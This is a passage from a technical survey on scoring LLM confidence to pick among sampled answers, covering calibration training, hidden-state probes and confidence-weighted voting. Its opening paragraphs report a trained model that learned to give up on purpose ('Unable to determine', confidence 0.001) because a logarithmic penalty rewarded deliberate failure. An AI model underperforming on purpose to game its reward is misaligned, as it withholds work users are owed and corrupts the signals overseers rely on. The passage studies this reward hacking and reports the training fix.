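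The form of the penalty affects what the model learns. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) replaced the squared penalty with a logarithmic one, which also favors honest reporting. With this penalty, the model often learned to give up. On one algebra problem, it answered "Unable to determine" with a confidence of 0.001.

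With the logarithmic penalty, a model does better on average by giving up on any problem it can solve less than about 65 percent of the time. If it has an even chance of solving a problem and accurately reports 0.5, its average reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. If it fails on purpose and reports a confidence near zero, its reward is about 0. Pavlenko and colleagues removed this incentive by training the solution tokens only on correctness and the confidence-statement tokens only on the confidence penalty, so the model no longer gains by giving up.

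### Does the training improve selection?

The RLCR reward encourages the model to distinguish its correct samples from its wrong ones. On the coat question, where 40 percent of the samples are correct, a model that always states a confidence of 0.4 earns an average reward of 0.16, while one that states 1 for every correct sample and 0 for every wrong one earns 0.4. But a model can earn much of the reward just by learning which questions it tends to get wrong, which doesn't help a selector choose among samples for the same question.

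Wu and colleagues' training raised the pooled AUROC of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 0.715 to 0.902 on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 0.786. In a separate test of selection on the same problems, the trained confidence did better than both majority voting and the confidence stated by the model with ordinary training. They give this result only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

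Pavlenko and colleagues tested selection among up to 16 samples from Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, GSM8K and AIME problems. Choosing the most confident sample and weighting votes by confidence both became more accurate as the number of samples grew. RLCR and the split training performed about equally. A third version had the lowest calibration error on MATH-500, 0.020 compared with 0.032 for the split training, but did worse in the weighted vote because fewer of its samples were correct. The researchers conclude that once a model is reasonably well calibrated, its confidence serves mainly as a tie-breaker.

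One of their examples shows how a trained model can avoid endorsing its own argument. The prompt asks the model to analyze its solution before giving a confidence score. On a geometry problem about two touching semicircles, the model answered 7/2. In its analysis, it reworked the problem and got the correct answer, 14/3. It then gave its original answer a confidence of 0.15, which would have been a good reason for a selector to pass over that sample.

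Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, found no such benefit from RLCR. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in three ways, with GRPO, RLCR and RLCM, and compared plain and weighted votes on the same samples. GRPO is ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. RLCM, their own method, also rewards a wide gap in confidence between the promising and unpromising stages of a response.

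| Training | Source of confidence | Single sample | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCM | Probe | 62.7% | 73.3% | 74.8% | +1.5 |
| GRPO | Probe | 62.9% | 71.9% | 72.3% | +0.4 |
| RLCR | Stated number | 58.9% | 68.3% | 67.5% | −0.8 |

Only the last row tests stated confidence. The other two rows use a probe on the model's hidden states, so the table compares different signals as well as different kinds of training.

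Wang, Zuo and colleagues attribute the loss to coarse scores. Most of the RLCR model's stated confidences were close to zero, with a smaller cluster around 0.5, and the median was 0.01. If every sample states 0.01, the weighted vote is the same as the plain one. If one or two samples state 0.5 and the rest state 0.01, each of those samples counts as much as fifty others and they largely decide the result, which helps only if they are unusually reliable.

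The same paper's calibration results complicate this explanation. They show the RLCR model to be overconfident on every benchmark, with an average confidence of about 95 percent on MATH-500. The distribution with a median of 0.01 must therefore come from a different set of responses, and it's unclear which set resembles the votes more closely. The changes are also small. If the averages weight five mathematics benchmarks equally, as in the paper's main results, one question on a 30-question AIME contest moves them by 0.7 points, which is about the size of the 0.8-point loss.

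The two studies of RLCR don't necessarily conflict, because they started from different models. After RLCR, the calibration error on AIME problems was about 0.09 for the Qwen2.5 model and between 0.24 and 0.32 for the reasoning model. The same reward evidently doesn't produce equally useful confidence in every model, so a developer can't assume it will help a model choose among its samples.

### Larger commercial models

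Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Results for larger models mostly concern calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. A model that always stated its own average accuracy, $a$, would score $a(1-a)$, which is a useful baseline.

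| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |

The first three models' confidence clearly separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done just as well by stating 69 percent confidence every time, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was a large improvement over it.

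The usefulness of stated confidence also depends on the task. Wu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.706 for GPT-5 on BeyondAIME, a mathematics benchmark, and 0.838 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite pattern, with 0.699 on BeyondAIME and 0.556 on SimpleQA.

These comparisons are all between answers to different questions, so they don't show whether a strong model states higher confidence in its correct answers than in its wrong answers to the same question. Anyone with ordinary access to such a model could test this by sampling several answers to each question. P(True) is harder to test because Claude and the newer Gemini models don't return token probabilities.

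## Do hidden activations show which sample is right when the output does not?

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's hidden state, which is a list of 5,120 numbers in Qwen3-14B. The model computes token probabilities directly from only the last layer's states, so the hidden states could contain information about a sample's correctness that neither its text nor its probabilities show.

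### How to build the score

To train a probe, a developer needs samples that a program or another language model has labelled right or wrong. The developer also chooses which layers and tokens the probe reads. A linear probe computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a vector with one weight for each entry of $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to bring $p$ close to 1 for correct samples and close to 0 for wrong ones. The selector computes $p$ for each new sample and returns the sample with the highest value. Some methods use the hidden state of a single token near the end of the response, while *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) uses the hidden states of every token at every layer.

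A probe trained this way may learn to recognize easy problems instead of correct samples, which doesn't help with selection. One remedy is to subtract each problem's average hidden state from the states of its samples, as *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does for diffusion language models. The paper then finds the direction from the average state of failing samples to that of passing samples, and scores a new sample by how far its state lies along that direction.

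Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, build the remedy into the training. Their verifier, a small network that scores candidate solutions, gives sample $i$ a score $s_i$. If $P$ is the set of correct samples for a problem and $N$ the set of wrong ones, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|P||N|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right)$$

The coat question has two correct samples and three wrong ones, so the sum has six terms, one for each pair of a correct and a wrong sample. A term is 0.31 if the correct sample scores one point higher than the wrong one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Adding the same amount to every score for a question does not change the sum, so the verifier cannot reduce it by giving higher scores to all the samples for an easy question. Questions with only correct or only wrong samples contribute no terms.

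With samples from Qwen3-1.7B, a verifier trained this way chose a correct solution to 85.9 percent of GSM8K problems. The same network reached 83.9 percent when trained to classify each sample separately. On MATH-500 the difference was 0.3 points, less than the variation between training runs.

### Answers that a model recognizes but rarely produces

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe can rank answers better than scores based on the model's output. They asked three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a product. For each question they drew 1,000 answers at random, plus one with greedy decoding. Another language model compared the answers with a reference answer. For 64 percent of the questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so the researchers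 added it.

The metric was how often a correct answer scored above a wrong answer to the same question. This is close to within-question AUROC, except that ties get no credit. The output-based scores were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

The researchers used a linear probe on the activations of one layer, which they chose using separate questions. They trained it on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. With a random set of questions, the correct answers would come mostly from questions the model can answer and the wrong ones from questions it can't, so a probe could learn to detect which questions the model can answer instead of which answers are correct.

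The probe ranked answers better than every output-based score for all three models and all four types of question. The best output-based score was always P(True), and the share of pairs the probe ordered correctly was on average 40 percent higher. For example, if P(True) ordered 50 percent of pairs correctly, a probe with that advantage would order 70 percent correctly. The advantage was 57 percent for Gemma 2 9B but only 14 percent for Llama 3 8B.

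One question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. The table shows Gemma's scores.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | near 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | near 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
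| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | near 0 | near 0 | 0.002 |

The probe ranks the correct answer above the wrong one in all eight pairs, compared with five for P(True) and three for the generation probability. Gemma never produced the correct answer "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe would have chosen "Volvo", which is also correct, from the answers Gemma did produce.

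Across all questions, the probe helped selection much less than the 40 percent figure suggests. These are averages over the three models.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Most probable answer | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Coverage | 44.3% |

The probe captured 34 percent of the headroom and the vote 28 percent. The probe's ranking advantage was far larger on Gemma than on Llama, but it beat the vote by only 1.1 points on Gemma, compared with 1.7 on Llama. A better ranking over all pairs evidently doesn't guarantee a better top choice. The selection test also leaves out P(True), the strongest alternative to the probe in the ranking test.

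### What adding the correct answer changes

When Gekhman and colleagues included the reference answer in every set of samples, the probe's accuracy rose from 23.7 to 32.0 percent. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A selector can't get this gain in practice, because the correct answer isn't known and so can't be added to the samples. The 32.0 percent is also less impressive than it looks, because adding a correct answer to every set raises coverage to 100 percent, and the probe captures only about 22 percent of that larger headroom.

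Adding the correct answer to the samples also affects the ranking comparison. The models produced no correct answer to 56 percent of the questions, so these questions would otherwise have no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to compare. Including them tests whether a score ranks a correct answer that the model almost never gives above the incorrect ones. Generation probability is bound to do badly here, because a likely answer would have appeared among the samples. P(True) doesn't have this disadvantage, so it is the fairer comparison.

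The probe may also have learned to favor names in the style of the reference database. Its correct training examples matched the wording of the reference answers exactly, while its wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce odder text. Style is unlikely to explain the whole result, because many wrong answers are ordinary names too. Adding wrong names from the same database would show how much style explains.

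### A strong probe that selects no better than a vote

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on middle-layer activations at the last token before the final answer, using answers to 10,000 questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They tested it on ten samples per question from each of two reasoning models, using TriviaQA and three other factual datasets. The table shows AUROCs for Qwen3-14B. "Answer frequency" scores a sample by how many of the ten samples gave the same answer.

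| Questions | Probe, pooled | Probe, within question | Answer frequency, within question | Stated confidence, within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.639 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.558 |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.576 |

On one model, the probe's within-question AUROC across the four datasets combined was 0.650, compared with 0.637 for answer frequency. On the other model, Ministral-3-8B, answer frequency did better, with 0.669 compared with 0.637 for the probe. The probe beat stated confidence on both models. But choosing the sample with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote, at every layer and for every number of samples.

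Much of the high pooled AUROC therefore came from recognizing which questions the model could answer. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in token-probability scores.

Two design choices could have weakened the probe's ability to compare answers to the same question. Xi and colleagues trained it on all kinds of questions, including those the model didn't know, which lets the probe use the shortcut that Gekhman and colleagues tried to prevent. Their probe also reads the hidden state before the model writes its final answer. A more flexible probe with an extra layer was no better, so the linear form wasn't the problem. The two studies still agree about selection, since even with the precautions in *Inside-Out*, the probe beat the vote by less than 2 points on average.

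### A verifier that compares samples of the same problem

HSRM takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of each reasoning step and uses a network with about 2 million parameters to turn the sequence of states into a score. Li and Zhu trained it on 64 labelled samples per problem, or 32,000 samples for GSM8K. They then used it to choose among eight solutions from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The test problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME and OlympiadBench.

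They also trained a similar network on the text of the same solutions. The table shows the results on GSM8K for the smallest Qwen3 model.

| What the verifier reads | Accuracy, best of 8 | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 82.2% | 0.519 |
| Last hidden state | 86.1% | 0.691 |
| Hidden state at each step | 86.3% | 0.714 |
| The same, from the last four layers | 86.9% | 0.724 |
| Text and hidden states | 86.2% | 0.707 |

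Reading the hidden states clearly worked better than reading the text, but this doesn't show that the text lacked the information. The text network was trained from scratch on only 500 problems, while the hidden states come from a model that had already learned to process mathematical text. A 7-billion-parameter reward model that sees only text did about as well as HSRM on GSM8K and better on the harder benchmarks, so a capable model can extract the information from the text. HSRM needs roughly 100,000 times less computation per sample than that reward model, because generating the solution already produces the hidden states.

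A larger text verifier, with 55 million parameters and trained on the same problems, beat HSRM in only one of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

Scores that need no training came closer to HSRM's accuracy. For each combination, Li and Zhu compared HSRM with the most accurate of several simple rules, such as choosing the solution with the highest total log-probability, the lowest entropy or the fewest tokens. HSRM was more accurate in 12 combinations, equal in two and less accurate in two, with an average advantage of 0.6 points. This comparison favors the simple rules, because a developer would have to choose one in advance and no single rule was best everywhere. Still, the margins are small, with HSRM's largest gain being 2.4 points, for the smallest model on GSM8K, and its largest loss 1.6 points on AIME, or about one problem in 70.

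On MATH-500, HSRM's within-question AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.60, which by the two-sample formula captures only 7 to 19 percent of the headroom. On GSM8K, the AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68.

Li and Zhu did not compare HSRM with a majority vote, the obvious alternative when every problem has one short answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, HSRM chose a correct solution from eight samples on 56.8 percent of MATH-500 problems. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, a majority vote over eight samples from the same model was right on 58.6 percent of MATH problems. The test sets and sampling settings differ, so these results don't show which method is better, but they give no reason to assume that HSRM is.

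For models that reason at length before answering, it matters which tokens' hidden states are read. Reading only those after the reasoning raised within-question AUROC for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 from 0.672 to 0.884. Li and Zhu suggest that a hidden state in the middle of the reasoning can reflect a mistake that the model later corrects. Accuracy rose only from 86.3 to 87.0 percent, probably because few problems still had both right and wrong samples.

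### Comparing the start and end of the reasoning

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, replaced the trained network with averages. For each sample, they subtract the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end:

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}}$$

The subtraction gives one list of numbers per layer. It is meant to remove what the prompt contributed and leave the change that the reasoning produced. CLUE averages this change over 10,000 correct samples and, separately, over 10,000 wrong ones, all from older mathematics problems. It classifies a new sample as correct if its change is closer to the success average than to the failure average. To rank samples, CLUE uses only the distance to the success average, calculated at each layer and then averaged over layers.

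Liang and colleagues drew 64 samples per question from three reasoning models. In the table, the "closest" sample is the one nearest to the success average.

| Model and questions | Single sample | Vote of 64 | Closest sample | Vote of closest 16 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 45.0% | 56.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Nemotron 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 63.3% |
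| Nemotron 1.5B, GPQA | 41.9% | 44.4% | 46.5% | 44.4% | 83.8% |
| Polaris 4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Polaris 4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Polaris 4B, GPQA | 55.2% | 56.6% | 52.5% | 59.6% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek 8B, AIME 2024 | 87.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek 8B, AIME 2025 | 75.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek 8B, GPQA | 54.9% | 61.1% | 56.6% | 62.6% | 94.9% |

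The closest sample was right more often than a random one in eight of the nine rows. It beat the plain vote over all samples in four rows, tied it in two and lost to it in three. Letting only the 16 closest samples vote was better than the full vote in seven rows and never worse. This suggests that CLUE is more useful for discarding bad samples than for picking a single winner.

Each year's AIME set has only 30 questions, so the largest gain over the vote, 13.3 points, comes from four questions. Most of the other AIME gains come from one or two. Liang and colleagues also tried several sizes for the smaller vote on the same test questions, which makes the best result look somewhat better than it would on new questions.

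CLUE's accuracy as a classifier also needs a baseline. It correctly labelled 81.1 percent of Polaris's samples on AIME 2024, but 79.2 percent of those samples were correct, so labelling every sample as correct would have done nearly as well. For Nemotron, whose samples were mostly wrong, CLUE reached 80.9 percent, while labelling every sample as wrong would have given 55 percent. That is a clear gain over the baseline, although the figure pools samples from different questions.

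The method helped little with two models trained mainly to imitate worked solutions, and it helped more with two trained by reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning exposes a model to its failures as well as its successes, which makes its hidden states differ between right and wrong answers. This explanation is still a guess, because it rests on two models of each kind and differences of about one AIME question.

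### Scores that use no labels

CLUE has no network to train, but it still depends on 20,000 correctness labels. Tang and Yang (2025), in *SR-GRPO*, proposed a score that uses none. They put the hidden states of a response's tokens into a matrix $H$, one row per token, and compute its stable rank:

$$\frac{\|H\|_F^2}{\|H\|_2^2} = \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The values $\sigma_1^2, \sigma_2^2, \ldots$ measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions, from largest to smallest. The stable rank is 1.25 if they are 8, 1 and 1, and 2.5 if they are 4, 3 and 3. A response scores higher if its hidden states spread over many directions instead of concentrating along one. Tang and Yang report that choosing the response with the highest stable rank was 11.3 points more accurate than greedy decoding on average.

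Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, got much worse results with stable rank as a baseline. They drew up to 99 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of factual questions and MATH-500. Stable rank did clearly worse than a majority vote, and its accuracy sometimes fell as they added samples. HSRM, by contrast, gained up to 1.2 points or stayed the same on GSM8K and MATH-500 when Li and Zhu increased the number of samples from 8 to 64.

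The two findings about stable rank can both be true, because a rule can beat greedy decoding and still lose to a vote. Marina and colleagues think elaborate wrong answers can spread over many directions, while a short correct answer may use only a few. They did not test this explanation, but it would account for the falling accuracy, since best-of-N gets worse with more samples when wrong answers have the more extreme scores.

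Another score computed without labels did better. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) uses the length of the hidden-state vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) near the end of a response. Selecting samples by this length improved on the base model for every model and benchmark in the study. But a high score computed without labels shows only that the hidden state is large or spread out. Checking whether this goes with correct answers still requires labelled questions.

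### Correctness or style?

Comparing samples for the same question rules out difficulty as an explanation, but not writing style. Like self-certainty, a probe could give higher scores to samples with numerical calculations, whether or not the calculations are right.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested for this by giving other programs the same text the probe's hidden states came from. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for every token. It answered logic questions about whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe used only the first 48 tokens of each response, and Kirin left out responses that stated an answer within those tokens.

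Across 1,164 questions, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.683. Token probabilities and simple facts about the question, such as the number of steps in its proof, reached 0.681. In 73 pairs of samples from the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74 percent of the time (95 percent interval, 64 to 83 percent), so it was detecting more than the question's difficulty. But a classifier that only counts words, giving rare ones more weight, reached 75 percent on the same pairs. A language model that Kirin trained to read the text scored 72 percent.

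The probe and the word counter may both have been detecting that a sample would answer early. In 185 of 237 pairs, the wrong sample went on to state its answer earlier than the correct one, and the probe ranked 76 percent of these pairs correctly. On the other 52 pairs, it was right 52 percent of the time. An early answer is a useful warning sign, but a selector could detect it by looking at where the answer appears in the text.

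*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found a small advantage for hidden states over text. For a 4-billion-parameter model, a classifier using text features reached an AUROC of 0.778, and a probe on the hidden states reached 0.814. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by 0.037. Most of what the probe could predict was therefore also available from the text.

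### Does the signal carry over to new tasks?

A probe that has learned patterns specific to one dataset should fail on another. Li and Zhu trained HSRM on GSM8K or MATH-500 and used it on OlympiadBench without further training. It beat the 55-million-parameter text verifier for every size of Qwen3 and came close to the 7-billion-parameter reward model, though all three fell far short of coverage. The transfer shows that HSRM learned something that applies to other mathematics problems, but this could still include style. For example, short solutions may be more likely to be correct on all three benchmarks. Simple rules such as total log-probability also came within 1.6 points of an HSRM trained on OlympiadBench itself, and they need no labels.

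Transfer is weaker between less similar tasks. CLUE's averages came from mathematics, and on the science questions in GPQA its closest sample was more accurate than a random one by 4.6 points for Nemotron and 1.7 for DeepSeek, but less accurate by 2.7 points for Polaris. When Liang and colleagues computed new averages for a mixed set of questions on subjects such as law, finance and physics, CLUE classified only about 60 percent of samples correctly. The probe that Xi and colleagues trained on TriviaQA had a within-question AUROC of 0.743 on TriviaQA and 0.561 on SimpleQA. The same probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.864 on MATH-500, but this could again come mostly from telling easy problems from hard ones.

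Kirin's result did not clearly extend to other settings either. The probe correctly ranked 53 percent of same-question pairs on GSM8K, and 57 percent of the logic pairs with a related version of the model. Both intervals include 50 percent.

### What the labels add

A probe's score depends on the labels it was trained on as well as the model's hidden states. In Li and Zhu's experiments, training the probe on 500 labelled GSM8K problems instead of 25 raised its within-question AUROC from 0.612 to 0.716. The hidden states came from the same model each time, so the improvement came from the added problems and their labels. A fair comparison should therefore also include other methods that learn from the same labels, such as a good text classifier.

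A probe's success is also limited as evidence about the model, because a probe trained on labels can extract a pattern that has no effect on what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability of some score to rank correct answers above wrong ones, and by that definition their probe shows that the models know more than they express. To show that a model uses the pattern a probe finds, a researcher has to change that pattern in the hidden states and see whether the answers change as expected.

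Kirin tried several such changes, including pushing the hidden states in directions that probes had found, running the layers more times on questions that the probe marked as hard, and training a small add-on to respond to one of the directions. None improved the model's answers. Other methods or stronger changes might still work, so this doesn't prove that the model ignores the signal.

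## Can a confidence signal correct the majority vote?

A score that is too weak to pick one sample can still be useful in a vote. In a weighted vote, each sample counts in proportion to its score, and the answer with the largest total wins. A correct answer given by a minority of samples can then win if those samples score high enough.

### How large the difference in weights has to be

Suppose $n_c$ samples give the correct answer, with average weight $\bar w_c$, and $n_w$ samples give the leading wrong answer, with average weight $\bar w_w$. Their totals are $n_c \bar w_c$ and $n_w \bar w_w$, so the correct answer beats the wrong one if

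$$\frac{\bar w_c}{\bar w_w} > \frac{n_w}{n_c}$$

On the coat question, the wrong price leads by three votes to two, so the correct samples need an average weight more than 1.5 times that of the wrong ones to win. The model's stated confidences are 0.9 and 0.8 for the correct samples and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 for the wrong ones. The ratio of the averages is 1.59, so the correct price wins by 1.7 to 1.6. If the fluent wrong sample gets 0.95 instead of 0.5, the wrong price wins by 2.05 to 1.7.

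The condition also explains why one correct sample of weight 2 lost to four wrong ones of weight 1 in the earlier example. The ratio of weights was 2, and it had to exceed 4 for the correct answer to win.

Drawing more samples doesn't remove this requirement. As the number of samples grows, the vote shares approach the model's answer probabilities and the average weight for each answer converges, so a weighted vote has its own ceiling, much like the modal ceiling of a plain vote. If a model gives a wrong answer 40 percent of the time and the correct one 30 percent, the correct samples need weights at least a third higher on average, whether there are 50 samples or 5,000.

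Raw confidence scores seldom differ enough to overturn anything but a close vote. If correct responses have an average self-certainty of 18 and wrong ones 17, the ratio is 1.06, so weighting votes by self-certainty could overturn a wrong majority of 52 to 50 but not one of 55 to 50. Most methods for weighting votes therefore amplify small differences between scores.

### Weighting by rank

Kang and colleagues combine self-certainty with voting by using only the order of the scores. They rank the $N$ samples from the highest score to the lowest and give the sample with rank $r$ a weight of

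$$(N - r + 1)^p$$

The paper calls this Borda voting, after a method for counting ranked ballots. If $p$ is 0, every sample has the same weight and the rule is a majority vote. As $p$ grows, the top sample dominates and the rule turns into best-of-N. With five samples and $p = 1$, the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The lone correct sample in the four-to-one example has weight 5 and loses to the other four, which total 10. It wins only once $p$ reaches about 2.5.

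For $p = 1$ there is a simple link to within-question AUROC. Suppose there are many samples and only two answers, with a share $c$ of the samples correct and an AUROC of $A$. A correct sample outranks, on average, a share $c/2 + (1-c)A$ of all the samples, and a wrong one outranks $(1-c)/2 + c(1-A)$. Multiplying each by its number of votes shows that the correct answer wins if

$$c - \tfrac{1}{2} + c(1-c)(2A-1) > 0$$

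At realistic AUROCs, weighting votes by confidence rank can overturn only close votes. If the score is no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5), more than half of the samples must be correct for the right answer to win, as in a plain vote. An AUROC of 0.6 lowers that threshold from 50 to 45 percent, and an AUROC of 0.67, about the best value for self-certainty on recent models, lowers it to 42 percent. Even with a perfect ranking, the threshold is 29 percent.

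The gains that Kang and colleagues measured are small, as this would suggest. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MATH.

| Rule | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 58.60% | 63.40% |
| Highest total self-certainty | 59.06% | 63.51% |
| Borda voting, p = 0.5 | 59.08% | 63.71% |
| Borda voting, p = 1.2 | 58.86% | 64.10% |
| Highest average self-certainty | 46.92% | 32.94% |

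All five rules use the same samples and scores, but at 64 samples the last rule is only a little over half as accurate as a plain vote. It returns the answer whose samples have the highest average self-certainty and ignores how many samples gave that answer. A wrong answer that appears once can win with one unusually high score, while a common answer's average includes all its ordinary scores. Drawing more samples produces more of these one-off answers, so the rule becomes less accurate. At 64 samples, it is well below the 49 percent accuracy of a random pick.

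Across four benchmarks, with two sample sizes for each, Borda voting with $p = 1.2$ raised average accuracy from 56.15 to 56.51 percent. On MATH, the best value of $p$ was 0.5 with 8 samples and 1.2 with 64. Setting $p$ to 2 lowered accuracy with 64 samples to 60.02 percent. Kang and colleagues compared these values on the test questions themselves, which makes the best results look slightly better than they would on new questions.

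### Weighting by the end of the response

Zhou and colleagues also use rank weights, with $p = 1$, but they rank the responses by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens, where they had found more information about correctness. They compare this with a plain vote over the same 256 samples. The AUROC in the table is for the logit gap over the whole response.

| Model | Within-question AUROC | Plain vote | Late-token weights | Change |
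|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 75.43% | 76.45% | +1.02 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.656 | 62.11% | 64.38% | +2.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 79.63% | 81.31% | +1.68 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.568 | 91.39% | 91.49% | +0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 84.98% | 84.94% | −0.04 |
| Average | 0.615 | 78.71% | 79.71% | +1.00 |

The three models with an AUROC near 0.65 gained between 1 and 2.3 points, and the two with lower values gained almost nothing. Five models are too few to tell whether AUROC explains the difference or something else does, such as having less room to improve when the vote is already right 91 percent of the time. Using only the last 500 tokens matters less than the weighting itself, since ranking by the whole response already gave 79.45 percent.

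Zhou and colleagues also cut the number of samples, using a different part of the response, its first 1,000 tokens. Their system samples a question until 32 responses have a logit gap above a set threshold over those tokens, or until it has drawn 256 responses. Easy questions reach the target sooner. The method used 82.4 percent fewer tokens. The savings come from deciding how many responses to sample for each question, which is a cross-question decision. On the reduced samples, voting with late-token weights was right 79.54 percent of the time, compared with 78.44 percent for a plain vote.

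### Weighting by what the model says about its answer

Confidence-informed self-consistency, or CISC, is the method behind the comparison of calibration and selection by Taubenfeld and colleagues. It turns the confidence $c_i$ of each sample into a weight with the same softmax function that models use for tokens:

$$\tilde c_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly confidence counts, because the ratio of two samples' weights is $e^{(c_i - c_j)/T}$. It is separate from the temperature used to generate the samples. A very high $T$ gives a plain vote, and a very low one gives best-of-N. For example, P(True) values of 0.98 and 0.95 have a ratio of only 1.03, but at $T = 0.02$ the first sample counts 4.5 times as much as the second. In the four-to-one example, the correct answer wins at any $T$ below about 0.72.

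Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine models from 2024, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and a set of varied reasoning tasks. They used a tenth of the questions to choose a temperature for each combination of model and confidence score. With P(True) as the score, a weighted vote over ten samples was as accurate as a plain vote over 18.6 samples on average, which is the 46 percent reduction in samples reported earlier. A weighted vote over five samples matched a plain vote over 8.4. Without the softmax step, the reduction at ten samples was only 32 percent.

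The gain in accuracy was much smaller. With ten samples each, CISC was 1.1 percent more accurate than a plain vote in relative terms, so a vote that is right 70 percent of the time would improve by about 0.8 points. The accuracy of a plain vote rises very slowly after the first few samples, so it needs many more samples to match even a small gain.

CISC adds little computation because the model has already processed the question and the response, so it only needs to process about 20 more tokens and generate one. With P(True), CISC needs access to that token's probability, but it also works with stated confidence.

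### Letting only the most confident samples vote

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, proposed a method called DeepConf that looks for weak spots within a response. It takes the self-certainty $C_i$ at each step, computed over only the most probable tokens, and averages it over a sliding window $G$ of, say, 2,048 steps:

$$C_G = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} C_i$$

A response can be scored by its least confident window, on the theory that a single breakdown can ruin a solution even if the rest is fluent. Other versions average the lowest tenth of the windows or use only the last 2,048 tokens. The scores weight the votes, and DeepConf can also keep only the top 10 or 90 percent of responses before voting.

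Fu and colleagues tested this on five reasoning models, from 8 to 120 billion parameters, taking each vote over 512 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and four sets of contest math problems. A plain majority vote was right 83.0 percent of the time, averaged over 23 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Part of the response scored | All samples vote, with weights | Only the top 10 percent vote |
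|---|---|---|
| First 10 percent | 83.0% | 81.9% |
| Whole response | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| Least confident window | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2% | 84.5% |

Weighting votes by these raw scores barely changed the result, because the ratios between the scores are so close to 1. Nearly all the improvement came from discarding samples. With the same filter, using local windows instead of the average over the whole response added about half a point.

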